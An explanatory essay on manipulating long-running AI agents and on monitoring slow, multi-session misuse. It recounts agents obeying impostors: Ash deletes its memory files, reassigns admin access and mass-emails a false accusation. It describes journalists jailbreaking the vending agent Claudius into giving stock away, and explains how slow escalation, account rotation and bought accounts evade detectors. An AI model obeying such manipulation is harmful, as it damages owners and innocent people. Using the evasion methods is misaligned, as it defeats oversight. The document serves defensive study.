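Ash did resist another researcher who repeatedly asked it for sensitive information about other people. It refused to cooperate further, and when the researcher changed their display name to "Chris", it noticed that the account was the same.

The researcher then opened a new private channel under the false name. From there, Ash could not see the earlier conversation, in which it had expressed suspicion. It accepted the researcher as its owner and followed instructions to delete its memory and character files and reassign administrative access.

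A stronger identity check would have stopped this impersonation, but it would not have preserved the agent's suspicion. Nadia benefits from the same gap when she opens a new chat and the model has no information about yesterday's refusal. To close the gap, the developer has to keep a record of suspicious conduct that the agent can consult in every channel.

Agents can also warn one another. A researcher, Natalie, had asked each of two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug had refused and Mira had complied. When both agents posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel, Doug pointed out that Natalie was making the same requests of each of them and called it social engineering, meaning manipulation that exploits trust. Mira replied that it would stop granting such requests from her. Nobody had told the agents to compare their experiences, but doing so revealed a pattern that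 Mira had missed.

But shared warnings can also spread false accusations. In a test after the two weeks had ended, Natalie posed as Chris and falsely told Ash that a man called Haman Harasha was planning serious harm. She asked Ash to warn as many people and agents as possible, and Ash emailed its whole contact list and others. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for agents, but couldn't because its account was suspended for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, people were asking Natalie about the message.

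An accusation in an agent's memory could affect how it treats someone for months, and other agents might count copies of one lie as independent evidence. A useful warning would therefore need to name its source and describe the alleged conduct, so that an agent or its owner could check it. Doug's warning was easier to check because Mira had received the same requests from Natalie.

Doug and Mira also recognised a more direct attempt at manipulation. A researcher emailed them, posing as their owner, Andy, and said an impostor now controlled Andy's Discord and email accounts. Both agents refused to follow the email's instructions. Mira noted the urgency, the appeal to authority and the attempt to make it distrust established contacts.

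The agents correctly concluded that the warning was false, but their check was weak. They asked for confirmation through Andy's Discord account, which, according to the email, an impostor controlled. An impostor would have given the same answer as Andy. The agents then treated each other's agreement as further evidence, though both had relied on that account. If the warning had been true, they would have ignored their real owner and continued to obey the impostor.

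The failures with Alex, the private channel and the false accusation all involved Ash, which ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The difference in results may come from the models, the researchers' tactics or chance, and this kind of study can't separate these causes. Doug and Mira were not generally immune, since they carried out many other requests from people who had no authority over them.

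### A shopkeeping agent in a newsroom

Project Vend tested a long-running agent in a job with a measurable result. Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, had a version of Claude called Claudius run a small office shop. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers through Slack.

In the first phase, in 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and its customers were Anthropic employees, who talked it into discounts and free goods. When one of them questioned the discounts, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days. According to Anthropic, it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions to make harmful substances. The pressure weakened its business judgement, but there is no sign in this phase that it made Claudius less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

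Claudius also departed from its usual persona without being asked to. On 31 March it referred to a conversation with someone who did not exist, and overnight it claimed to have visited the Simpsons' fictional home to sign a contract. The next morning it told customers it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It later explained the episode to itself as an April Fool's joke and returned to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the change or why Claudius recovered.

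The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes the experiment's move to a newsroom for three weeks in November 2025. Claudius started with $1,000 and instructions to make a profit. While only a handful of people could message it, it refused to buy a PlayStation 5 or sell cigarettes. Its resistance weakened after the newspaper let nearly 70 journalists message it.

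One of them, Katherine Long, spent hours trying to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. After more than 140 messages, Claudius announced that everything would be free for two hours. Another journalist then made up a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, accused Claudius of breaking it, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red. The newspaper returned the PlayStation, which may be why its headline put the loss at only hundreds of dollars.

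For the second part of the trial, Anthropic supplied a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a supervising agent called Seymour Cash. For a while Claudius rejected price cuts and special orders. Long then returned and used forged documents to claim that the company's board had suspended Seymour's authority and all profit-making sales.

Claudius told Seymour that the documents looked like an attempted fraud, and Seymour demanded confirmation from a board member. But after the two agents discussed it further, Seymour accepted the supposed decision, and everything became free again. The agents had recognised the manipulation but did not act on this consistently. A rule in the payment software that prevented sales at a loss would have applied whether or not the agents kept resisting.

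Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals because its context had filled up with instructions and old conversations. This is plausible, given the effects of long contexts in other experiments, but nobody tested it by giving the same model a shorter history. The number of people pressing Claudius also rose as its history grew. Anthropic also said Claudius had fewer safeguards than Claude has in the company's public products.

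### What improved the shop

The supervisor, Seymour, also had a mixed record in Anthropic's own offices. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's December report on the second phase, reports that discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half after Anthropic added Seymour. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which also cost the shop revenue. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started to make money despite its supervisor.

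Seymour had many of the same weaknesses as Claudius because both ran on the same underlying model. They sometimes messaged each other through the night and ended up talking about "eternal transcendence". Lu and colleagues had produced a similar mystical style in Llama and Gemma by pushing them far from their usual persona. The resemblance suggests that Seymour and Claudius may also have moved away from their usual persona, but Anthropic did not report measurements of their activations.

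Fixed procedures helped more. Claudius now had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, and its inventory system always showed what each item had cost. It could also collect payment before placing an order. After these changes, along with newer models and better instructions, the shop rarely had a loss-making week. Some of the improvement may have come from reduced pressure, since Anthropic's employees had begun to tire of asking for deals.

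Claudius remained easy to mislead in other ways. One employee persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted on a name for the supervising agent. Claudius then mistook this for a vote on who should be chief executive and announced that a human employee had won the job. Anthropic's staff had to reinstate Seymour. The second phase tested better tools and procedures but added no new defences against jailbreaks, so its results don't show how well the best protection a provider could offer would work.

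### Ending an abusive relationship

A person who faces endless demands can stop answering, but Ash had no way to mute a user or stop processing messages. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then replied again whenever someone new addressed it. An agent needs such a control for its decision to leave to have any effect. The control should apply to the person causing the trouble, because Ash's refusal to respond to everyone included people who had done nothing wrong.

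In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer apps. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), the models can do this when a user persists with abuse or harmful requests and several attempts to redirect them have failed, or when the user asks. Anthropic instructs the models not to end a conversation when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. It introduced the feature mainly as a precaution in case models have welfare, which it remains highly uncertain about.

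The ability to end a conversation does little to stop a persistent adversarial user. The user can't send more messages in the ended conversation, but can start a new chat at once, or edit an earlier message and continue from there in a new branch, which preserves the context up to that point. Restarting takes almost no effort, and the user keeps everything they have learned about which approaches work.

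In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) measured how often models choose to leave conversations. They gave models a tool for ending the conversation, a phrase that would end it, or a direct question about whether to continue. In tests on real users' past chats, three downloadable models left between 0.28% and 32% of conversations. After allowing for errors in the method, the researchers estimated a realistic range of 0.06% to 7%. That would mean 600 to 70,000 exits a day in a service with a million daily conversations.

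Many of those exits would be unwelcome. Models left after harmful requests and abuse, but sometimes after a user asked for role-play or correctly pointed out a mistake. People complained that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which could end tense conversations, did so too often.

Letting a model leave a conversation might stop some attacks that get past its refusals. In tests on two small Qwen models, jailbreaks reduced refusals but increased exits. The models left without refusing in at most 2% of cases with no jailbreak, and in up to 34% with one. Some of these figures are estimates, because a model that leaves at once gives no answer to classify. In those cases, the researchers multiplied the chance of leaving by the separately measured chance of not refusing. The tests also used single messages, so they can't show whether a model would leave after weeks of manipulation.

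Commercial models may end conversations far less readily. In 2025, a reporter tried to provoke Claude into ending a conversation, but it kept chatting, according to The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*. One attempt is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Anthropic's instruction that Claude end conversations only as a last resort. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, points out that Anthropic has not published figures on how often Claude does this.

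Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's rules have also prohibited sustained and needless cruelty towards its models (Anthropic, *2026 Usage Policy update*, 2026). Ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research remain allowed. According to Sood (*Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, 2026), Anthropic still enforces this mainly by ending the conversation, and the policy doesn't explicitly mention banning users for this conduct. The conversation-ending feature now covers Claude Code as well as the chat app, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12*).

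The new rule would hardly affect Nadia, because Anthropic aims it at repeated cruelty with no discernible purpose, and she is polite and has an obvious purpose. Anthropic's rules against fraud already cover what she wants, but the model can leave the conversation on those grounds only if it recognises what she is doing.

A model can end its relationship with a user, rather than just one conversation, only if its decision lasts into later sessions. Auren, a paid app built on Claude, lets the model block a user for a period it chooses, or permanently. Ensign and colleagues report that permanent blocks tend to follow only abuse or serious violations of the app's terms. The power to block gives the model's decision more force, but it also makes a mistake more harmful, and a model that sees only one conversation may not have enough evidence for a permanent ban.

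A provider could let the model end the conversation immediately, then review the account's longer record before imposing any lasting restriction. For an agent like Ash, the owner could do the review, as Chris eventually did. The agent would need a reliable way to reach its owner and permission to pause the dispute, so that a user like Alex couldn't extract another concession while it waited for an answer.

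## Detecting change that is too slow to notice step by step

Providers rely on misuse monitors to flag accounts for a review of their longer record, but a monitor that judges each message separately can miss a user whose requests become only slightly riskier each time. Factory inspectors had a similar problem in the 1950s, when they wanted to detect a worsening production process before any single batch looked bad.

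The statistician Ewing Page published a solution in 1954, the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM. To apply it to a conversation, the provider needs a risk score for each turn, here between 0 and 1. The score could come from the text or from the model's internal state, such as its distance from its usual persona. The test keeps a running total *S*, which starts at 0, and after each turn replaces it with

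max(0, *S* + score − *k*).

It raises an alarm when *S* exceeds *h*. The allowance *k* is the level of risk the provider treats as ordinary, and *h* is the total excess it will tolerate.

Suppose Nadia moves towards the bank messages gradually, so that the score on turn *t* is 0.1 + 0.05*t*, with *k* set to 0.2 and *h* to 1. The first two turns add nothing to the total. Over turns 3 to 7 it rises to 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.75, and on turn 8 it reaches 1.05 and sets off the alarm. A monitor that requires a single score of 0.6 would raise an alarm only on turn 10. If Nadia's score instead levelled off at 0.25, that monitor would never raise an alarm, but the cumulative sum would do so after 21 turns at that level.

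Omar, who really does train bank staff, may also average 0.25, and the test would flag him just as quickly. Raising *k* to 0.3 would mostly prevent that, but the test would then flag Nadia's rising scores on turn 10, no sooner than the simple threshold would.

The provider also has to decide what happens to *S* when a chat ends. If it returns to 0, Nadia can stop after turn 7 every day and never cause an alarm. If it carries over and she repeats the same seven turns the next day, the alarm comes on the sixth turn of that day. But harmless turns reduce *S*, so eight spreadsheet questions that each score 0.1 would cancel everything she had accumulated on the first day. *S* could fall more slowly after harmless turns, as in *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots that lowers its risk score by only 0.03 after each harmless turn. An honest user's occasional high scores would then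 also stay in *S* for longer.

### A baseline that the user can move

Since a fixed allowance treats Omar unfairly, a provider might prefer to compare each user with their own past. It could keep a baseline for each user and move it a quarter of the way towards each new score. The monitor would raise an alarm if a score was 0.3 or more above the baseline.

Nadia's scores still rise by 0.05 per turn, but now the baseline rises with them. Each turn, the gap between her score and the baseline becomes three-quarters of the old gap plus 0.05. The gap therefore settles at 0.05/0.25, or 0.2, and the alarm never sounds. The table assumes that her baseline starts at 0.1.

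| Turn | Score | Cumulative sum (alarm above 1) | Personal baseline | Gap (alarm at 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 0.41 | 0.19 |

A slower baseline, in which each new score has a weight of 0.1, would catch this rise on turn 9, when the gap passes 0.3. But Nadia could keep the gap below 0.3 by raising her score by less than 0.03 per turn, so a smaller weight would slow her down but not stop her.

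Security researchers worked out the limits of this kind of manipulation long before chat assistants existed. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) studied detectors that keep an average of past data and accept anything within a distance *r* of it. Because the detector learns from whatever it accepts, an attacker can gradually drag the average towards data it would once have rejected. If each new point has a fixed weight of 1/*n*, then *i* points can move the average by

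(*i*/*n*) × *r*.

Nadia's baseline follows the same rule with *n* = 4 and *r* = 0.3, so she can move it by almost 0.075 per turn.

The attacker's progress is much slower if the detector keeps every point and weights them all equally. If it starts with *n* points, *i* more can move the average by at most ln(1 + *i*/*n*) × *r*. With *n* = 100, moving the average by five times *r* takes 500 points under the fixed weight and about 14,700 when the detector keeps every point. However, this detector also adjusts very slowly to honest changes, such as a new job. Kloft and Laskov confirmed on recorded web traffic that progress against a detector with limited memory is roughly linear, even when the detector discards the old point most similar to each new one.

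They also considered an attacker who supplies only a share ν of the data. With a fixed weight, the attacker can then move the average by at most ν/(1 − ν) × *r* in expectation, however long the attack lasts. For a share of 5%, the limit is about 0.05*r*. This limit protects a baseline that many users share, because one account supplies very little of the data, but it doesn't protect a personal baseline like Nadia's, because she supplies all of it.

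Personal baselines are better at catching sudden changes. The man in the earlier example lost his job and now wants to break into his former employer's systems. If his score jumps from 0.1 to 0.5, the gap of 0.4 triggers an alarm immediately, whereas the cumulative sum rises only to 0.3. A provider could run both tests and limit how far a personal baseline may rise above the average for all users. It could still give Omar a higher allowance if his employer confirmed his job.

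### Detectors that read the whole conversation

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the cumulative-sum test to jailbreaks. Its system estimates the risk at each turn from the internal state of a small Qwen model. It converts the estimate to log-odds, subtracts a fixed average for harmless conversations, and adds the result to a running total. If the total is high but still below the alarm level, a second small model simulates the next three turns, both with an attacker's messages and with harmless ones. A large difference between the two outcomes triggers an early alarm.

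On the main test, the alarm came an average of 1.11 turns before the first harmful reply. Without the cumulative sum, the lead grew to 1.49 turns and the system detected 93.8% of attacks instead of 88.7%, but it also flagged 13.8% of harmless conversations instead of 7.9%. The main benefit of adding up evidence in this system was therefore fewer false alarms.

Yan and colleagues note a proof that, for a given rate of false alarms, no other method detects a change sooner than this test. But the proof concerns a sudden change from one known pattern to another, which doesn't describe a user who chooses how fast to escalate.

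Other detectors learn what an attack looks like from examples. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained at the security company Zscaler. The model summarises each turn as a list of numbers, then looks for patterns across the turns. The paper compares it with Claude Opus 4.7 judging the same conversations.

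In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) focus on where to set the threshold. They collect conversations in which an attacker tries to jailbreak a model, mark the first harmful reply in each, and choose the least strict threshold that stops enough of them in time. For a 90% guarantee with 60 conversations, it has to stop 55. The threshold then has at least a 90% chance of stopping a new attack, provided that new attacks resemble the collected ones. When they calibrated on some attack strategies and tested on others, the guarantee held in most cases but not all. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, since a system that ended every conversation immediately would satisfy it.

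| Detector | Test conversations | Attacks that got through | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Generated attacks, with harmless chats on the same topics | 11.3% | 7.9% |
| Hu and colleagues | 14,038 conversations from many sources | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, tested by Hu and colleagues | The same 14,038 | 21.7% | 5.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Generated attacks and harmless chats | 3.4% to 12.5% | 5% |
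| Zhang and colleagues | Human attackers' prompts and real users' harmless chats | 19.8% and 47.2% | 5% |

The last two rows come from the same method, so detection seems considerably harder with human attackers and real users than with generated text.

*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used a recurrent network, which updates a summary of the conversation after each turn instead of rereading everything. The network had an F1 score of 0.84, against 0.67 for two detectors that judge messages separately. F1 combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. The attacks had a median length of seven turns and the harmless conversations only four, so length may have helped the detector tell them apart.

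These tests involve change over minutes, but Nadia has a year. The attacks in Yan and colleagues' main test last about five turns on average, and Hu and colleagues' detector discards all but the latest 24 turns. Albrethsen and colleagues point out that an attacker can defeat a fixed window by spreading the attack over a longer period.

A long conversation may still contain too little data for a reliable test. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) ran five standard change detectors, including CUSUM, on 100-turn dialogues in which a model tracked budgets or stock. Accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within the first 20 turns. With the detectors set to limit false alarms, none gave an early warning that worked across models, and a single dialogue could reveal only very large drops. The main version averaged over 20 turns, so most of the decline had already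 happened by the time it could compute a full average.

Şenol studied accuracy that declined without any attacker, but a misuse monitor would also be affected by the shortage of data. Combining all of an account's sessions would give the monitor more data, if the provider still has them and can tell that they belong to the same person.

### Why a signal can fade over a dialogue

More text doesn't always help detection. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) studied GradSafe, a detector that pairs a request with the reply "Sure" and calculates the gradient, which is how the model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. For harmful requests, the gradient tends to point in a characteristic direction, so GradSafe scores each request by how closely its gradient matches that direction.

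One test of GradSafe used Llama 3.1 8B and the 537 successful human jailbreaks that Li, Han and colleagues released in 2024. GradSafe scored groups of consecutive user messages, and each conversation received its highest group score. The measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Text scored at once | Human jailbreaks, Llama | Automated escalation, Llama | Human jailbreaks, Qwen 2.5 7B |
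|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Three messages | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Seven messages | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All the user's messages | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On Llama, the detector did worse as it read more text. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which gradients from harmless messages pull the combined result away from the harmful direction. Simple averaging has the same effect. One score of 0.8 among nine of 0.1 gives an average of 0.17, which looks ordinary. Qwen's results don't fit this explanation, since scoring all the messages worked best there, though still poorly.

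Automated escalation was a more serious problem for this detector. The 149 successful attacks came from Crescendo, one of the multi-turn methods that did well under strict conditions in the earlier comparison, and their user messages mostly looked less suspicious than ordinary users' messages. Crescendo tends to use neutral, formal language, and the harmful material appears in the model's replies, which the detector doesn't read. A monitor for slow escalation therefore probably has to read both sides of the conversation.

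The choice of harmless conversations mattered just as much. The three-message version had an AUC of 0.98 against polite synthetic chats about subjects such as cooking and travel, but the 0.76 in the table against real users' chats. The threshold that flagged 8.7% of the synthetic chats flagged 90.9% of the real ones.

Other detectors have also raised false alarms during ordinary use. In *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026), filters based on suspicious wording flagged 35% to 50% of harmless sessions, because ordinary users also write phrases such as "peer-reviewed". *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) reports that another detector flagged 24.7% to 57.6% of ordinary harmless sessions, because it reacted whenever an agent looked something up in memory before sending a message. Its developers had first measured its false positives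 on the wrong kind of session.

*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) includes 76 harmless conversations that open like scams, the most relevant kind of test for users like Omar. The paper's detection system flagged five of them, or 6.6%, though with so few conversations the true rate could be from about 3% to 15%.

### Notes that carry a warning into the next chat

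A provider can record a worrying fact separately so that it isn't lost among hundreds of harmless messages. OpenAI's safety summaries, introduced in May 2026, carry such facts into later chats for a limited time. ChatGPT can then calm the situation, withhold harmful details or suggest something safer.

In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 Instant across several chats, safe responses improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. Within one long chat, related changes to training improved them by 16% for harm to others and 50% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. If the 52% is a relative increase, safe responses might have risen from 20% to about 30%, leaving about 70% unsafe, or from 60% to about 91%, leaving about 9% unsafe.

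OpenAI also checked the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because a false note could make the model suspicious of an innocent person in later chats. In everyday conversations, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes.

The tests covered people who might hurt themselves or someone else, and OpenAI reports no results for users who were trying to get around the safeguards. Unlike a person in crisis, who has little reason to hide the warning signs, Nadia would want to hide them. If a similar system covered fraud, she could also wait for the note about her first request to expire. Keeping notes longer would make waiting harder for her, but it would also prolong the effect of any mistake.

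### When nearly every alarm is false

Suppose one session in 10,000 is adversarial, and a monitor detects 85% of these but also flags 2.5% of harmless sessions. In a million sessions, it would detect 85 of the 100 adversarial ones and also flag about 25,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about one in 295 of its alarms would be correct.

When the thing a detector looks for is rare, even a small false positive rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones. This is called the base-rate problem. Many published tests include so many attacks that the problem doesn't show in their results. In Hu and colleagues' test, 42% of the conversations were attacks, and 95.9% of the detector's alarms were correct. If only one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, about 0.3% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. At that attack rate, a detector that catches 85% of attacks would need a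 false positive rate below 0.009%, or about one false alarm per 12,000 harmless sessions, for half of its alarms to be correct.

Repeated visits give the provider more evidence. An adversarial session is 34 times as likely as a harmless one to cause an alarm, so each alarm multiplies the odds of an adversarial user by 34. If one account in 10,000 is adversarial in every session and the monitor's errors are independent, the probability that a user is adversarial is 0.3% after one alarm, 10% after two in a row and 80% after three.

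Each session without an alarm divides the odds that the user is adversarial by 6.5. Three alarms are therefore a cause for concern if they come in three sessions, but an honest user should expect close to that many in 100. At this false positive rate, 92% of honest users would have at least one alarm in 100 sessions.

A patient adversary can exploit this by keeping most sessions ordinary, so that three alarms in 100 sessions look like bad luck. Omar's alarms, by contrast, are all caused by his job, so they aren't independent. A system that multiplied the odds after each alarm would soon be almost certain, wrongly, that he was a fraudster.

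### Responses short of a ban

After a single alarm from this monitor, the odds are about 294 to 1 that the session is harmless. A response is therefore worthwhile only if the harm it would prevent in an adversarial session is more than 294 times the harm it would do to an honest user. A second automated check could easily meet this condition, because it delays most people by a few seconds at most. Leaving a dangerous detail out of one reply may also meet it when the potential harm is serious. Closing an account that someone has relied on for two years would rarely be justified.

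A second check can also make human review practical. If it had the same error rates as the first and made independent mistakes, it would reduce the 25,000 alarms per million sessions to about 700, of which one in ten would be correct. But the two checks would probably make many of the same mistakes, particularly about people like Omar.

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, built a defence with three levels of response. One model rates the risk of the current message, *R*, from 1 to 5, while others judge the earlier conversation and the assistant's replies. If *E* is the strength of the concern about those earlier turns, the basic score is

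*R* + (1 − (*R* − 1)/4) × *E*.

The system answers normally up to a score of 2, answers with extra safety instructions up to 3.5, and refuses above that. A message with an *R* of 2 would get a normal answer in a clean conversation, but if *E* were 2.4, its score would be 3.8 and the system would refuse. The earlier turns matter less as *R* rises, and not at all when *R* is 5. The system also adds a penalty when the score has not fallen over three turns.

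In tests on two small models, this cut the success rates of two multi-turn attacks from 73–100% to 0.2–4.0%. Against one of the attacks, more than 70% of first refusals came on the second turn or later, so checking only the opening message would have missed most of those attempts. Nearly all first refusals came by the third turn, however, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that attacks spread over much longer conversations may be harder to catch. The analysis added 15 to 22 seconds per turn on their hardware.

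The researchers found it easy to give attacks a high score, but harder to avoid giving harmless requests a high score too. On a test of safe requests that sound dangerous, the defence raised the refusal rate from 9.6% to 12.4% on Qwen and from 16.0% to 18.8% on Llama.

After its first refusal, the system refuses everything else in the conversation. Without this rule, one attack's success rate on Llama rose from 1.6% to 5.2%, so the rule stops some attackers from recovering after a refusal. But the test of safe requests used single messages, so it couldn't measure how the rule affects honest users. If the system wrongly refused just 1% of harmless turns, independently of one another, 39% of honest 50-turn conversations would end in a permanent refusal.

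A temporary restriction would suit a long relationship better. The assistant could become more cautious about one subject, keep helping with everything else, and relax if later evidence supported the user's explanation. Nadia might notice the change and learn roughly where the limit is, so the provider has a reason to start with measures she can't see, such as a second check or a longer retention period for the flagged chat. Omar couldn't see these measures either, so he couldn't correct a mistake until the provider told him about the restriction and gave him a way to appeal.

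## Account identity and the cost of starting again

Restrictions, appeals and bans all apply to an account, and Nadia can open another one. The provider then has no record of her refused request, much as Ash stopped treating a researcher as suspicious after a move to a new channel. But if she saved a copy of the assistant's notes, she can import them into the new account, and the model will still have the note that she trains bank staff.

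An account is a login and the record that the provider attaches to it. A person is the human who uses it. A coalition is a set of people or accounts that pool the answers they receive. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between a linkable group, meaning requests that a service can connect to each other, and an access coalition, meaning a party that can combine all its answers.

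| Case | Accounts | People | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A family shares one account | 1 | Several | One if they work together, otherwise several |
| A user sells an old account to a stranger | 1 | 2, one after the other | 2, unless they cooperate |
| Nadia runs ten accounts | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten fraudsters have an account each and share the results | 10 | 10 | 1 |

If a teenage son uses the family account to seek forbidden help, his mother's ordinary requests make his behavior look better than it is, and a ban removes them both. The sold account's record is accurate, but it describes the previous owner. Nadia's activity is split across ten accounts, so no single record shows much. Knowing exactly who owns each account would still not reveal that the ten fraudsters are working together. A provider tries to judge individual people from account records, but the harm depends on what a group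 can assemble by working together.

### Why free new names hurt newcomers

Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) studied what happens to cooperation when people can freely take new names. One of its examples is a woman who won sympathy in an online eating-disorder group with invented troubles. After the members found her out, she did the same in other support groups. After a similar hoax, another group, for parents of premature babies, began checking that its members really were parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

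In their model, a fraction α of a large population leaves in each period and the same number of newcomers arrives. Players meet in random pairs and play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see what a name has done in the past, but not who is using it.

If names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation with a mild rule under which they cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous period. But if players can freely change names, one can defect and return under a new name, and the others will cooperate because they treat that player as a newcomer.

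Newcomers therefore have to be worse off than established players. Suppose α is 0.1. Betraying a cooperative partner gains 1 point, and the betrayer has a 90% chance of still being in the game next period, so starting again must cost at least 1/0.9, or 1.11 points. In the equilibrium that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", newcomers cooperate with established players, who defect against them with probability *q*. This makes a newcomer's expected payoff lower than an established player's by *q*(2 − α). If mistakes are very rare, the smallest *q* that deters betrayal is

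*q* = 1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α)).

When α is 0.1, established players defect against newcomers 58% of the time. A newcomer can expect about −0.05 points in the first period, while an established player can expect 1.06. The population as a whole loses α/(2 − α) of the payoff from full cooperation, which is 5.3% when α is 0.1 and 11% when α is 0.2.

Other rules seem kinder to newcomers but don't work much better. Players could welcome newcomers and all stop cooperating permanently after any defection. Nobody would then choose to defect, but one mistake or one vandal would end cooperation. Players could also mistreat newcomers only after a period in which somebody had defected, but in a large population somebody defects by mistake in almost every period. Friedman and Resnick prove that when the population is large and mistakes sometimes happen, no equilibrium does appreciably better than dues. Any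 equilibrium has to leave newcomers worse off than established players, and the least wasteful way to do this is for established players to take from newcomers, because they gain part of what newcomers lose. Keeping newcomers at low stakes wastes more because nobody gains.

The proof doesn't apply directly to AI assistants, whose users deal with a provider rather than each other. But for bans to matter, the provider also has to make a new account less valuable than an old one. In the earlier deterrence example, an attempt had an expected gain of 5 and the provider caught half of all attempts, so the penalty for starting again would have to be at least 10. Suppose the only penalty is a probation in which the service is useless, honest use is normally worth 1 per period, and the discount factor is 0.95. The probation would then have to last 15 periods, for honest newcomers as well as returning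 banned users. If it only halved the value of the service, even a permanent probation would not be enough.

### Accounts that change hands

Once an established account is worth more than a new one, people have a reason to buy and sell established accounts. A banned user who would otherwise face 15 periods of probation can buy someone else's account, so starting again never costs more than the market price of an old account. The buyer may also get the seller's saved notes, which lead the model to treat the buyer as a familiar professional.

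*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is a name, which they can sell without their customers noticing. In this model, there is always a market for names, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. *Observable Reputation Trading* (Hakenes and Peitz, 2006) explains that this is because bad newcomers, unlike good ones, can't build a reputation by doing good work, so they have an interest in buying one. In a later version of the model, *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001) found that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure.

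Anyone can build a clean record on an AI assistant by asking harmless questions, such as how to use a spreadsheet, but an impostor can save time by buying an account that already has one. The more latitude a provider gives to accounts with long clean records, the more those accounts are worth, and the more profitable it is to create them in bulk for sale.

Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, argue that letting firms sell their names can hurt everyone. When sales are allowed, firms receive the full value of a good reputation at the sale but earn less from it while they are still working. In this model, all agents end up worse off if they discount the future, and banning these sales improves welfare when entry costs are high. This supports a rule against selling accounts, but the provider would have to notice the sales to enforce it.

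Buyers behave differently when customers can see the sale. Hakenes and Peitz use the example of German doctors who buy a retiring colleague's practice. Good doctors outbid bad ones for the practices with the most valuable patients, because a bad doctor would soon lose those patients. This depends on patients learning after one treatment whether the new doctor is good. A provider can't learn a new owner's intentions that quickly, so it would be safer to discount the old record when an account seems to have a new owner. A new device, country and payment card in the same week would suggest this, though an honest user who has just emigrated would show the same changes.

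### Finding one campaign behind many accounts

Large networks of false accounts already exist. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes services that use them to resell access to Claude. Their customers included AI companies that wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Each account averaged only about 670 exchanges. According to The Hacker News (2026), one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time, and a new account replaced each one that Anthropic banned.

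A monitor that follows each account separately can't do much about users who switch accounts. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) proposed such monitors in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* and acknowledged that attackers may rotate their accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) described a monitor that also compares accounts with each other in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. They designed it for campaigns that divide a harmful task among many accounts so that each conversation looks innocent.

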